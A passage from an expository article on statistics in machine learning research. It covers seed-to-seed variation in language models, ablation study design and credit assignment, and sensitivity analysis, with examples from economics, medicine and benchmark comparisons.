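Here *β* is the baseline's average score, and *I_c* is 1 for the new method and 0 for the baseline, so *β_c* is the new method's gain. *b_s* measures how much easier or harder sentence *s* is than average, and *ε* is the remaining variation. The gain is a "fixed" effect because the researcher cares about these two methods in particular, while the sentence effects are "random" because the sentences are a sample from many possible ones. To test for a difference, the researcher fits the model with and without *β_c* and checks whether it fits the scores significantly better with *β_c* included.

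Further terms can show whether a new method helps only with certain inputs, such as texts that are hard to read. The same approach also divides the variance of the scores by source. Hagmann and colleagues define reliability as the share that comes from differences between sentences, rather than from training settings or unexplained noise. If differences between sentences account for 60% of the variance, the reliability is 0.6, which is moderate on a common scale.

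One study tested a method for summarising news articles whose original paper had reported the best of ten runs. It trained the method five times and the baseline 18 times, then compared the best model from each. The new method scored 44.41 and the baseline 44.09 on a measure of word overlap with human summaries. The p-value was below 0.0001, but the gain was only a tenth of a standard deviation. Because the test compared two models picked for their high scores, it did not show that the method would beat the baseline again after retraining.

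The basic mixed-effects model above has no term for the training run. If five runs of a method are each scored on 10,000 sentences, the model treats the 50,000 scores as if they were separate evidence about the method, and the p-value will be too small. Adding a random effect for the run corrects this in principle, but five runs give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary between runs.

### Seed variation in large language models

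Language models are expensive to train from scratch, so few groups have measured how much they vary between training runs. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with seven billion parameters (weights) each, differing only in their starting weights. They concluded that the variation in scores between the models was generally much smaller than the 95% confidence interval that results from the limited number of test questions.

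However, this compares one standard deviation with 1.96 standard errors. Dividing the intervals by 1.96 gives a fairer comparison:

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard error from the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
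| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 3,610 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed difficult tasks) | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

For five of the 14 scores that Madaan and colleagues report, the seeds caused more variation than the questions. An error bar that accounts only for variation between questions would leave out more than half of the variance for those scores.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 smaller models, ten at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but two of the ten largest models were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in their errors during training. Models with similar scores also often gave different answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two models that differed only in their seeds agreed at about 0.5.

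Results can vary much more in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a particular purpose. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. They spent weeks trying to improve its accuracy with better data before they retrained one version with three different seeds. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, and the gap between the highest and lowest was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had been studying. In the lowest-scoring run, the model ignored the requested answer format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the others.

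They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per version, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40. These figures are rough because they depend on a standard deviation of 4.4 points estimated from only three runs, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 28 points. All three models reasoned in Greek almost without exception, so that result did not depend on the seed.

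Other recent fine-tuning studies found much less variation. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 points across three seeds for 7-billion-parameter models trained to program by reinforcement learning, and less than 0.5 points for 32-billion-parameter models. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports about 1 point for a 35-billion-parameter model. The paper's new method beat the baseline by 20.8 points on familiar kinds of task and 5.0 points on unfamiliar ones, and every run of the method beat every run of the baseline. These seeds capture variation only from the last stage of training, because the runs being compared started from the same partly trained model.

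Scores can also vary widely without retraining, because a finished model's answers are partly random. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated nine models 20 times each on three mathematics tests, one with only 30 questions. On the small tests, scores could vary by more than ten points between evaluations. For small models on the 30-question test, the gains that recent papers had reported from reinforcement learning all fell within the original model's range of scores.

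### Conclusions from a single large run

A leading language model can cost millions of dollars to train, so its developers will not train ten copies to measure how much the results vary. They can still use the usual confidence intervals and tests to draw conclusions about the finished model, but conclusions about the method that produced it are harder to justify.

Researchers with only one run of each model can take the standard deviation *σ* from repeated runs elsewhere. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2·*σ*, so it must exceed 1.96 × √2 × *σ*, or about 2.77*σ*, to be significant at the 0.05 level. If *σ* is 0.5 points, the threshold is about 1.4 points. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) applies this test to speech recognition systems that make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others.

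*SPICE* (2026), which presents a way of training a language model across many machines, has one run for each configuration. The team chose to use its computing budget for tuning hyperparameters instead of repeating runs, which is reasonable because poor tuning can distort a comparison as much as an unlucky seed. The paper cites a similar study in which the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had a standard deviation of at most 0.011 across four seeds. By the 2.77 rule, differences of up to 0.03 between two single runs could then be noise.

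Some teams repeat only part of their experiments. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) has three seeds per method at the smallest model size and one at the larger sizes. Its 95% intervals use a multiplier of 4.30 instead of 1.96 because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. The new design still beat each alternative significantly. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) instead has three seeds for the three-billion-parameter comparison that its conclusions rely on most. The effect on every category of downstream task had the same direction in all three, but the effect on recalling text word for word reversed in one.

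*Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) shows that more repetition is possible for models of moderate size. Nearly all its configurations, up to 3.1 billion parameters, were trained with three random seeds, which the paper notes is uncommon. In one configuration, training broke down in one of the three runs, so a single run would have shown either a failed method or no sign of trouble. The paper also found no gain from a more elaborate version of the method, and it used confidence intervals to report the largest gain still consistent with the data.

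A single run also gives some information about noise. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training, and the scores of successive checkpoints go up and down. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between these models also tended to vary a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run (*R²* of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). Developers can therefore use checkpoints to identify noisy benchmarks without training more models. They cannot use them to tell whether the whole run was unlucky, as with the 68.7 in the Greek experiment, because the checkpoints all come from that run.

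Developers often choose a recipe by comparing small models and then train one large model with the winner. Heineman and colleagues tested this with 25 training datasets by checking how often two 60-million-parameter models ranked a pair of datasets in the same order as two one-billion-parameter models did. The rankings agreed for 61% to 96% of pairs, depending on the benchmark, where guessing would give 50%. When scores were averaged over all 30 benchmarks, the rankings agreed for 68.9% of pairs, and averaging the last few checkpoints of each model raised this to 71.3%. The largest models tested were tiny by 2026 standards, so the results don't show how well such choices carry over to models that cost millions.

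## Ablation studies

Repeated runs can show that a method reliably beats its baseline, but not which part of the method is responsible. Machine learning researchers usually look for that part with an ablation study, the field's own form of causal experiment. Reviewers often ask for one.

Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, used the word "ablation" in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. He took it from biology, where it means removing part of an organism to learn what that part does. Engineers had built every component of their speech recognisers but did not know how much each one contributed. In the late 1980s, Cohen and Howe's *Toward AI Research Methodology* compared the evaluation of AI systems with the methods of the behavioural sciences and concluded that AI researchers had to develop their own methods. Ablation is probably the most widely used of these methods.

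### How researchers run an ablation

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a tutorial for beginning researchers, describes three ablation designs. In leave-one-out, researchers remove one part at a time from the full system. In add-one-in, they start from the baseline and add the parts one after another. In a component swap, they replace a part with a simpler or standard one. Krishnamachari considers the swap the most rigorous design when a natural substitute exists. Removing a layer makes a network smaller, so a lower score may only reflect the difference in size. Replacing the layer with an ordinary one of the same size avoids this problem.

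For *AblationBench*, Abramovich and Chechik (2025) collected 230 ablations from 83 conference papers. Of these ablations, 41% removed a part and 59% modified one.

Researchers also have to decide whether to train the reduced system from scratch. If they disable part of a finished model, they learn how much that model relies on the part. But a model trained without the part might have learned to manage without it. Showing that a new part improves the *method* therefore requires retraining without the part.

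### Parts that depend on each other

Suppose a new method adds two parts, A and B, to a baseline and raises accuracy from 80% to 83%. The columns below show two ways this could happen.

| | The parts work only together | Either part is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 80% |
| Baseline with A | 80% | 83% |
| Baseline with B | 80% | 83% |
| Both parts | 83% | 83% |
| Loss from removing A | 3 points | 0 |
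| Loss from removing B | 3 points | 0 |
| Gain from adding A to the baseline | 0 | 3 points |

If two parts of a method add 3 points to its score only when used together, removing either one lowers the score by 3 points. A reader who adds up the two losses would credit the parts with 6 points, twice the actual gain. If either part alone gives the full gain, removing one doesn't change the score, so both look useless even though removing both would lose all 3 points.

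An interaction measures how far the joint effect of two parts differs from the sum of their separate effects. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which analyses the information that robot-control models use, calculates it as

$$I_{A,B} = \mathbb{E}_S\left[V(S \cup \{A,B\}) - V(S \cup \{A\}) - V(S \cup \{B\}) + V(S)\right]$$

where *V* is the score and *S* is a set of other parts that are present. The 𝔼 means an average over different choices of *S*. With only two parts there is nothing to average, and the interaction is 83 − 80 − 80 + 80 = +3 when the parts work only together. When either is enough, it is 83 − 83 − 83 + 80 = −3. A positive value suggests that the parts complement each other, and a negative value that they overlap or interfere.

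Real systems can also behave this way. *Rainbow* (2017) combined six improvements to DQN, a program that learns to play Atari games. The median score over 57 games was 79% of human performance for DQN and 223% for the combination, a gain of 144 points. Two of the improvements, each added to DQN alone, raised the median by 85 and 39 points. If gains added up, only 20 points would remain for the other four. Yet two of those four were prioritized replay (learning more often from surprising experiences) and multi-step learning (using rewards from several moves at once), and removing either one from the combination caused a large drop. Medians don't have to add up exactly, but a mismatch this large suggests that the improvements overlap or depend on each other.

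### Testing combinations

A full factorial design tests every combination of a system's parts. With six parts there are 2⁶ = 64 versions, and training each with five seeds takes 320 runs. Leave-one-out ablation trains only the full system and the six versions with one part removed, which takes 35 runs.

A fractional factorial design is a compromise in which researchers train a balanced selection of the combinations. Each part is present in half of the versions and absent from the other half, so every run helps to measure the effect of every part. With six parts, 16 well-chosen versions and two seeds each take 32 runs, and researchers estimate each part's effect by comparing the 16 runs that include it with the 16 that don't. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the standard error of that effect is about 0.18 points. Leave-one-out with five seeds takes 35 runs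 and has a standard error of 0.32 points.

However, leave-one-out measures the value of a part within the proposed system, while a factorial design measures its average value over many combinations, some of which nobody would want to use.

*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) uses a fractional design to test an add-on that helps an AI coding agent write input files for GEOS, a physics simulator. The add-on has four parts: a search tool for the documentation, a cheat sheet, a tool that checks files for errors, and a step that runs the same check automatically when the agent tries to finish. The team ran eight of the 16 combinations, three times each, and scored the files from 0 to 1 by their similarity to correct ones.

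On 17 development tasks, the four versions with the search tool averaged 0.880 and the four without it averaged 0.917. The difference is about four standard errors, so the search tool probably made the files worse. The other three parts each changed the average by about 0.01 or less, roughly one standard error. However, this design cannot distinguish between some interactions. For example, an interaction between the search tool and the cheat sheet would look the same as one between the two error checks.

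The team then ran some of the versions on ten harder tasks it had set aside. The best version scored 0.789 and the plain agent 0.720, a gap of only about one and a half standard errors. Most of the plain agent's variation came from a single run in which it produced an unusable file. The add-on may well prevent such failures, as the team argues, but three runs are too few to be sure.

In *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, Forde and Paganini (2019) recommend studying main effects first and interactions later, as physicists often do. Researchers would first learn roughly how a standard kind of layer affects training, and then how its effect varies with the depth of the network. This saves computation when interactions are small. But if either of two parts is enough by itself, a researcher who removes only one part at a time (leave-one-out) would find no effect to follow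 up.

### Dividing the credit

Add-one-in tables credit each part with a share of the gain, but the shares depend on the order in which researchers add the parts. If parts A and B work only together, the one added last gets credit for the whole gain. A researcher who wants to promote B can therefore add it after A.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a cooperative game, removes this choice by averaging over all possible orders. For a system with *n* parts, the share of part *i* is

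$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\right]$$

Here *N* is the set of all parts, and the sum runs over every set *S* of parts that leaves out *i*. The bracket is the gain from adding *i* to *S*, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the parts in *S* come before *i*. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) explains that the parts' shares of the gain always add up to the total, and that a part that never adds anything gets zero.

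In both columns of the table, A and B get 1.5 points each. Shapley values therefore divide the credit sensibly but cannot distinguish parts that depend on each other from parts that duplicate each other. Researchers also need the interaction, so *IMPACT-VLA* reports both Shapley values and interactions.

*ModelLens* (2026), which presents a way to choose the best existing model for a task, compares leave-one-out with Shapley values on its own inputs. A model's name and its written description each helped considerably alone, but they added much less together because their information overlaps. Leave-one-out obscured this overlap. *HyperSHAP* (2025) applies Shapley values to hyperparameters. Researchers often switch settings one by one from default to tuned values to see which ones matter. *HyperSHAP* instead considers every subset of the settings, which also captures interactions.

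Six parts have 720 possible orders, but the formula needs only the 64 scores from a full factorial design. When there are more parts, researchers estimate the shares from a random sample of orders. This is practical when they can switch parts of a finished model on and off, as in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, which divides credit among the units of trained networks. Sampling takes much more computation when every combination requires a new training run.

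### Noise and retuning

Krishnamachari calls it a common failure to run ablations with one seed under one set of conditions. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.5 points, many drops in ablation tables are below the 1.4-point threshold for a significant difference between two single runs. He recommends using the same seeds, conditions and confidence intervals as for the main result, and correcting for the number of parts tested.

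Single runs are especially misleading when researchers chose the full system because it scored best. Suppose they train seven equally good versions once each and call the top scorer the full system. If they reuse those runs in the ablation table, the other six versions will score about 0.8 points lower on average, and every part will seem to help. New runs of all seven versions would remove this bias.

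Researchers also have to decide whether to retune the hyperparameters after each removal. A learning rate that suits the full system may not suit the reduced one, so some of the drop may come from a poor setting. Without retuning, an ablation measures the effect of deleting a part and changing nothing else. Retuning is a fairer test of whether a researcher could do as well without the part, but it takes much more compute. With 20 trial runs per search, retuning six reduced systems takes 120 extra runs, more than three times as many as the leave-one-out study itself.

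When a paper doesn't say whether its reduced versions were retuned, it probably overstates the value of each part, because the full system has usually had weeks of tuning.

### Comparison with experiments on people

An ablation resembles a controlled experiment in medicine or psychology, since researchers change one thing and compare the results with those of an unchanged control.

| | Clinical trial | Psychology experiment | Ablation study |
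|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers change | The treatment | The task or instructions | A part of the program |
| What they randomise | Which patients get the treatment | Which participants see which version | Starting weights, data order and other seeded choices |
| What they hold fixed | Dose, schedule, length of follow-up | Setting, timing, measurements | Data, test set, usually hyperparameters |
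| What the result directly covers | Patients like those in the trial | People like those in the sample | New runs of the same program on the same data |

Medical researchers need random assignment because they cannot make two identical copies of a patient, and without it the healthier patients might end up in one group. In an ablation study, machine learning researchers can copy everything except the part they are testing, which gives them tighter control than almost any experiment on people. The main thing they cannot keep equal so easily is their own effort, such as the time they spend tuning each version.

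A combination pill could beat a placebo because of only one of its ingredients, so US regulations require each ingredient to contribute to the claimed effect. Companies often show this with a factorial trial that compares the pill with each ingredient alone. No authority has a comparable rule for machine learning, and a paper can present a bundle of changes as one method without an ablation study.

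Ablations give weaker evidence about generalisation. A trial's patients at least represent a larger group of possible patients, but five seeds on one dataset give no direct evidence about other datasets or longer training. Distributional learning, the *Rainbow* improvement that gained 85 points when added to DQN alone, has the program predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) tested the same addition on smaller games and control tasks, with 100 runs per version on four of them, and found that it could lower the score. In *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021), removing distributional learning made no significant difference after 10 million frames of play, whereas in the original experiments its main benefit appeared only after about 40 million.

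These results may all be correct, because the value of distributional learning seems to depend on the game, the length of training and the other parts of the program. A claim that a component "contributes" some number of points is therefore incomplete unless it states those conditions.

### Gains credited to the wrong part

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, argued that researchers too often propose many changes at once without proper ablations. Sometimes a single change produces the whole gain, and readers wrongly conclude that all the changes are needed. The researchers can also seem to have done more work than necessary, when they did too little by skipping the ablations.

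Their main example, which Herrmann and colleagues also use, is the older language network that had hardly changed since 1997 but beat newer designs after proper tuning. Herrmann and colleagues also cite Sculley and colleagues, who observed in 2018 that several groups had found that earlier work in fast-moving areas missed improvements or insights because it lacked tuning or ablation studies.

Lipton and Steinhardt call ablation neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method and note that it can require too much computing. Researchers can also learn by examining errors or data closely. One study they cite did this with a reading-comprehension test and found that a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions, while only 2% required several sentences.

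*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) reported strong results on difficult puzzles from a small model trained on few examples. The model had a new architecture, inspired by the way the brain processes information at several levels and speeds. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, approximately reproduced the scores, including 32% on ARC-AGI-1, and then ran its own ablations, described in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. Replacing the hierarchical architecture with a similarly sized transformer, the standard design for language models, made little difference. Much of the performance came from an "outer loop" that repeatedly refines the model's answer, which the original paper had documented less thoroughly.

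Part of a gain can also come from how researchers use a finished model. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) examined another small model that solves these puzzles by repeatedly updating its internal state. Taking a majority vote over 1,000 attempts on altered versions of each puzzle raised the score by 10.75 percentage points over a single attempt. Voting would help many architectures, so comparing the model with voting to a baseline that answers only once would give the new design too much credit.

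The model also depended strictly on a label that identifies each puzzle. That test used an already trained model, so it does not show whether a model trained without labels could have solved the puzzles.

### How common ablations are

Few studies have directly counted how many machine learning papers include ablation studies. Abramovich and Chechik started with 203 papers, from earlier benchmarks and from best-paper awards at computer vision conferences, and kept the 83 that had both an ablation study and public code. So at least 83 of the 203 papers (41%) included an ablation study. These were not typical papers, so the share in the whole field could be higher or lower.

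There is better evidence on what reviewers want. Abramovich and Chechik searched about 89,100 reviews of some 22,800 papers submitted to ICLR from 2023 to 2025. About one review in five mentioned ablations, and 48% of the submissions had at least one such review. Some of these comments praise an ablation that is already in the paper. A language model therefore picked out the reviews that asked for a specific new one, and it found them for 5,960 submissions, or about 26%. (In a check against human readers, it counted the requests correctly in 88% of reviews.)

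In 41 of 50 submissions that Abramovich and Chechik checked, the authors accepted the reviewers' request for an ablation and added the experiment in their reply or a later version. These reviewers act somewhat like economics referees who ask for another robustness table. In a sample of 300 submissions with such requests, the acceptance rate was 31%, the same as for the conference as a whole, so a missing ablation does not seem to lead to rejection.

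These figures do not show how good the ablations were. Nobody in this work counted how many ablation tables reported results from more than one seed or included tests of parts in combination.

### AI systems that plan ablations

Abramovich and Chechik collected the papers and reviews to test whether language models can plan ablations. In one task, a model reads a paper through its method section and proposes five ablations, which a panel of three language models compares with those in the paper. In the other, it reads a full submission and proposes two missing ablations, which the panel compares with the reviewers' requests. The best system, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, found 45% of the original ablations on average. Models did no better when they worked through the files as agents than when they answered a single prompt.

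Ten doctoral students in machine learning also tried the first task, on one paper each. They scored about 0.65 and GPT-5.4 about 0.42, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the authors' ablations without proposing many others. The sample is small, and the gap may have narrowed because GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models.

The scoring gives a model no credit for good ideas that aren't in the original paper. Abramovich and Chechik checked 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals by hand and found that 58 matched ablations in the original papers and only seven others were valuable. The models were better at suggesting which part to remove than what to put in its place. When they proposed a modification, they often only varied a hyperparameter.

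## Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis checks whether a conclusion would survive different but equally reasonable choices about the data, the measurements or the calculations. Even a careful ablation study does not show this. Economists and medical statisticians run sensitivity analyses routinely. Machine learning researchers face similar choices but usually report the result of only one combination.

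### Leamer's challenge

Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, compares the economist to a farmer who notices that crops grow better under trees where birds roost and concludes that bird droppings raise yields. Another farmer attributes the same data to shade. The data cannot be used to separate the two explanations, because the droppings and the shade occur in the same places.

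Economists usually use regression to estimate the effect of one variable while holding others constant, but they have to decide which other variables to include. Leamer complained that they fitted perhaps thousands of regressions and reported the ones they liked.

Leamer used capital punishment as an example. A regression on 1950 data from 44 US states, with all the available variables included, estimated that each execution prevented about 13 murders, with a standard error of about 7. He then imagined researchers with different beliefs about the causes of murder, who each insisted on some variables and considered the rest optional. He calculated the lowest and highest estimates each researcher could get from any linear combination of the optional variables.

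| Researcher's belief | Variables always included | Murders prevented per execution |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment deters | Conviction, execution, time served | 0.9 to 22.6 |
| Murderers weigh costs and benefits | Punishment and economic conditions | 10.2 to 15.9 |
| An eye for an eye | Probability of execution | −1.9 to 28.7 |
| Poverty causes murder | Economic conditions | −12.4 to 25.6 |
| Murder is a crime of passion | Economic and social conditions | −4.1 to 17.3 |

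A negative number means executions were associated with more murders. Only the first two researchers could be sure of the direction of the effect, and Leamer concluded that the evidence was too fragile to believe. Economists already printed tables showing how an estimate changed when they added or dropped a few variables. He thought these tables covered almost none of the assumptions a reader might want to try.

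Leamer's remedy had critics too. *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* argues that his extreme bounds add no information, because they can be calculated from an ordinary test for dropping variables, and that they are as arbitrary as the selective reporting they were meant to replace. The ranges in the table do depend heavily on which variables a researcher calls optional, although Leamer at least printed all five. The Incidental Economist's *Leamer's EconTalk Interview* summarises a later reply by the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, who thought Leamer had identified the right problem but not necessarily the right solution. They put more faith in better research designs, such as natural experiments.

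### Unmeasured causes

A researcher cannot add a variable that nobody measured, but can calculate how much damage it might do. Suppose that crop yield *Y* depends on fertiliser *F* and light *L*:

$$Y = \alpha + \beta F + \gamma L + U$$

Here *β* is the effect of fertiliser, *γ* is the effect of light, and *U* is everything else. Suppose also that light rises by *r* on average for each extra unit of fertiliser. A researcher who leaves light out of the equation will estimate *β* + *γr* instead of *β*, so

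$$\text{bias} = \gamma \times r$$

The bias from omitting a variable is that variable's effect on the outcome times its association with the treatment. If each extra hour of daily light adds 200 kilograms per hectare, and the fertilised plots get half an hour more light a day, the bias is 100 kilograms per hectare. An estimated gain of 300 kilograms would then mean a true gain of 200. If either factor is zero, there is no bias. Random assignment helps because it makes that association zero on average.

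Collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce this bias. Leamer compares doing so to having a room full of people measure a coin with rulers. Adding three more rooms of people would halve the standard error, but a micrometer would give a more accurate answer. He also points out that the data contain no information about the size of the bias.

Statisticians therefore ask how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to overturn the result. Cinelli and Hazlett's method from 2020, which *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) also uses, rewrites the bias in terms of shares of variation:

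$$|\text{bias}| = \frac{s_Y}{s_D}\sqrt{\frac{R^2_Y\,R^2_D}{1-R^2_D}}$$

The measured variables leave some of the variation in the treatment and the outcome unexplained. The unmeasured cause explains a share *R²_D* of what remains in the treatment and a share *R²_Y* of what remains in the outcome. The standard deviations of these remainders are *s_D* for the treatment and *s_Y* for the outcome.

Cinelli and Hazlett recommend reporting a single number, the robustness value. An unmeasured cause that explains less than this share of the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome cannot reduce the estimate to zero. As *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) explains, a cause with a weaker link to one of them would need a stronger link to the other. For an estimate with *t* standard errors between it and zero, and *d* degrees of freedom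 (roughly the number of observations), the robustness value is

$$RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4+4f^2}-f^2\right), \qquad f = \frac{t}{\sqrt{d}}$$

If *t* is 4 and there are 1,000 observations, the robustness value is about 12%. With 100,000 observations and the same *t*, it is 1.3%. The two studies have almost the same p-value, but a much weaker unmeasured cause could explain away the larger study's result.

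Medical researchers often use the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced for risk ratios. If a treatment or habit multiplies a risk by *RR*, the E-value is *RR* + √(*RR*(*RR* − 1)). To explain the whole association, an unmeasured cause would have to be linked to both the treatment or habit and the disease by risk ratios at least this large. A doubled risk has an E-value of 3.4. Smokers have roughly ten times the lung cancer risk of people who never smoked, which gives an E-value of about 19. It is hard to think of an unmeasured cause linked that strongly to both smoking and lung cancer.

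Someone still has to judge how strong a hidden cause could plausibly be. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes the common approach, which is to compare it with a measured cause, for example by asking whether it could matter twice as much as income. But *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that researchers can define the relative importance of measured and unmeasured variables in many ways, and each leads to a different check.

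### Missing patients

Clinical trials avoid most of this problem by assigning patients at random, but investigators often lose touch with some patients before the trial ends. If the patients who leave are sicker than those who stay, the groups are no longer comparable. In 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation, where drug regulators agree on common rules, published an addendum on sensitivity analysis to E9, its guideline on trial statistics. Investigators who follow it plan checks on the assumptions behind their main analysis, including assumptions about missing data.

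One common check is a tipping-point analysis. Suppose a trial has 500 patients in each group and loses track of 50 in each. Among the rest, 36 patients on the drug (8%) and 63 in the control group (14%) die. If the missing patients died at the same rates, the totals would be 40 and 70 deaths, a clearly significant difference. The investigators then assume more deaths among the missing drug patients, keeping the control total at 70. At the 0.05 threshold, the result stops being significant when they assume that 14 of the 50 (28%) died.

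Readers can now ask whether patients who left the drug group were three and a half times as likely to die as those who stayed. That might be plausible if they left because of heart trouble, but unlikely if they left because they moved house.

### Specification curves and multiverse analysis

Psychologists developed ways to vary many analysis choices together. In 2016, Steegen and colleagues did this with a disputed study of whether women's menstrual cycles and relationship status affect their political preferences. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) describes how Steegen's team listed the decisions in the original study, such as how to estimate the start of a cycle, along with reasonable alternatives, and then ran the analysis for every combination. The team called the full set a multiverse. The result depended heavily on these choices, especially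 on which women counted as single.

In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) proposed a similar three-step method. Researchers first list all the specifications (versions of the analysis) that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant. They then plot the estimates in order of size and show underneath which choices produced each one. Finally, they test the whole set together, because all the specifications use the same data and 90 significant results out of 100 are therefore not 90 independent pieces of evidence. For instance, they can shuffle the treatment labels many times, redraw the curve each time, and count how often chance produces one as extreme.

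The published version, *Specification curve analysis*, applies the method to three findings from two papers, one about discrimination against people with distinctively Black names and the other about hurricanes with female names. One finding was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

Results also differ when independent researchers make the analytical choices. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 claims, each from a different study. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original result, and 57% came within 0.2.

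### The choices in a machine learning paper

A machine learning researcher who compares a new language model with an old one makes much the same decisions:

| Choice | Counterpart in economics or medicine | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Which countries, years or hospitals to study | 3 |
| Metric (the scoring rule) | Which outcome to measure | 2 |
| Prompt (the instructions the model receives) | How to word a survey question | 3 |
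| Tuning budget | How carefully to find the best dose of each drug | 2 |
| Baseline version | Which existing treatment to compare with | 2 |
| Test software | How to clean and code the data | 2 |

The options in the last column give 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 144 possible comparisons. A results table normally shows one of them, or a few that differ only in the dataset. If there are also three reasonable ways to average across tasks, the number rises to 432.

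Even the test software can change a model's score by a large amount. In 2023 the company Hugging Face, which runs a public leaderboard, compared programs that score models on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. The same 65-billion-parameter model scored about 64% with one program and 49% with another. The programs posed the questions slightly differently and used different rules to decide which answer the model had chosen.

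### Choosing the datasets

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the choice of tasks affects model rankings. It recalculated the average scores of about 55 models on every possible subset of the eight language tasks in SuperGLUE. The 70 subsets of four tasks produced six different winners, and the order of the top three models varied far more.

"The Benchmark Lottery" reports that the ranking of methods can depend on which tasks a benchmark includes and how their scores are combined. For Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs, it gives rankings on four subsets that each omit one task. In two of them, the winner was not the model that led on the full set. On 46 Atari games, the ranking of seven methods on a single game had an average correlation of only about 0.49 with their ranking by median score. Ranking them by mean score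 also changed the order.

The phrase "benchmark lottery" slightly overstates these results. Only six of the 55 models came first with any choice of four tasks. Many of the models were also close variants of one another, so small changes could easily reorder them. But papers often claim a small lead over a close competitor, and the rankings of close competitors changed most.

Task selection can also favour a whole type of model. Dehghani and colleagues point out that seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, require a model to compare two or more pieces of text. This suits transformers, which can relate every word in one text to every word in another. If GLUE had included other equally sensible tasks, researchers might have put more work into different designs.

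### Choosing the metric and the settings

In survival analysis, which predicts how long it takes until an event such as death or a machine failure, the results of comparing methods depend heavily on the scoring rule. Several comparisons had concluded that no modern method consistently beats the Cox model, a simple statistical method from 1972. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (Dening, Kavak et al., 2026) found that some of these comparisons had left out deep learning, and that one had included three deep learning methods without tuning them. Most papers in the field also judge methods mainly by the C-index, which measures how often a method correctly predicts which of two people will have the event first, so a method can score well even if its predicted probabilities are badly wrong.

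Dening and colleagues tested ten methods on 49 datasets, tuning each one separately for the C-index, the accuracy of its probabilities, and the accuracy of its predicted times. When they tuned XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, for probabilities instead of the C-index, its probabilities became much more accurate while its C-index hardly changed. When they tuned for the C-index or for probabilities, methods predicted event times better than a simple baseline in only about half of cases. Tuning for event times raised this to 72%.

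Dataset size also mattered. DeepHit, a neural network, was close to last on datasets with fewer than 5,000 observations and first on larger ones. The regularised Cox model remained a good default for small and medium datasets, so the earlier conclusion was right for the kind of data most earlier comparisons had used.

More than 100 of the 1,470 experiments failed, mostly because they ran out of time or memory or hit numerical errors. The team repeated its analysis using only datasets on which every method had finished, and the main findings stayed the same. This sensitivity analysis answers the objection that the slow methods were missing from the hardest datasets.

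Bell, Kampman and colleagues applied the multiverse idea to a dispute about optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. An earlier study had found that SGD with momentum, an old and simple optimiser, outperformed Adam, a popular one that adapts its step size for each weight. Two later teams found that SGD's advantage on an image task disappeared if researchers also tuned epsilon, an Adam setting they usually ignore.

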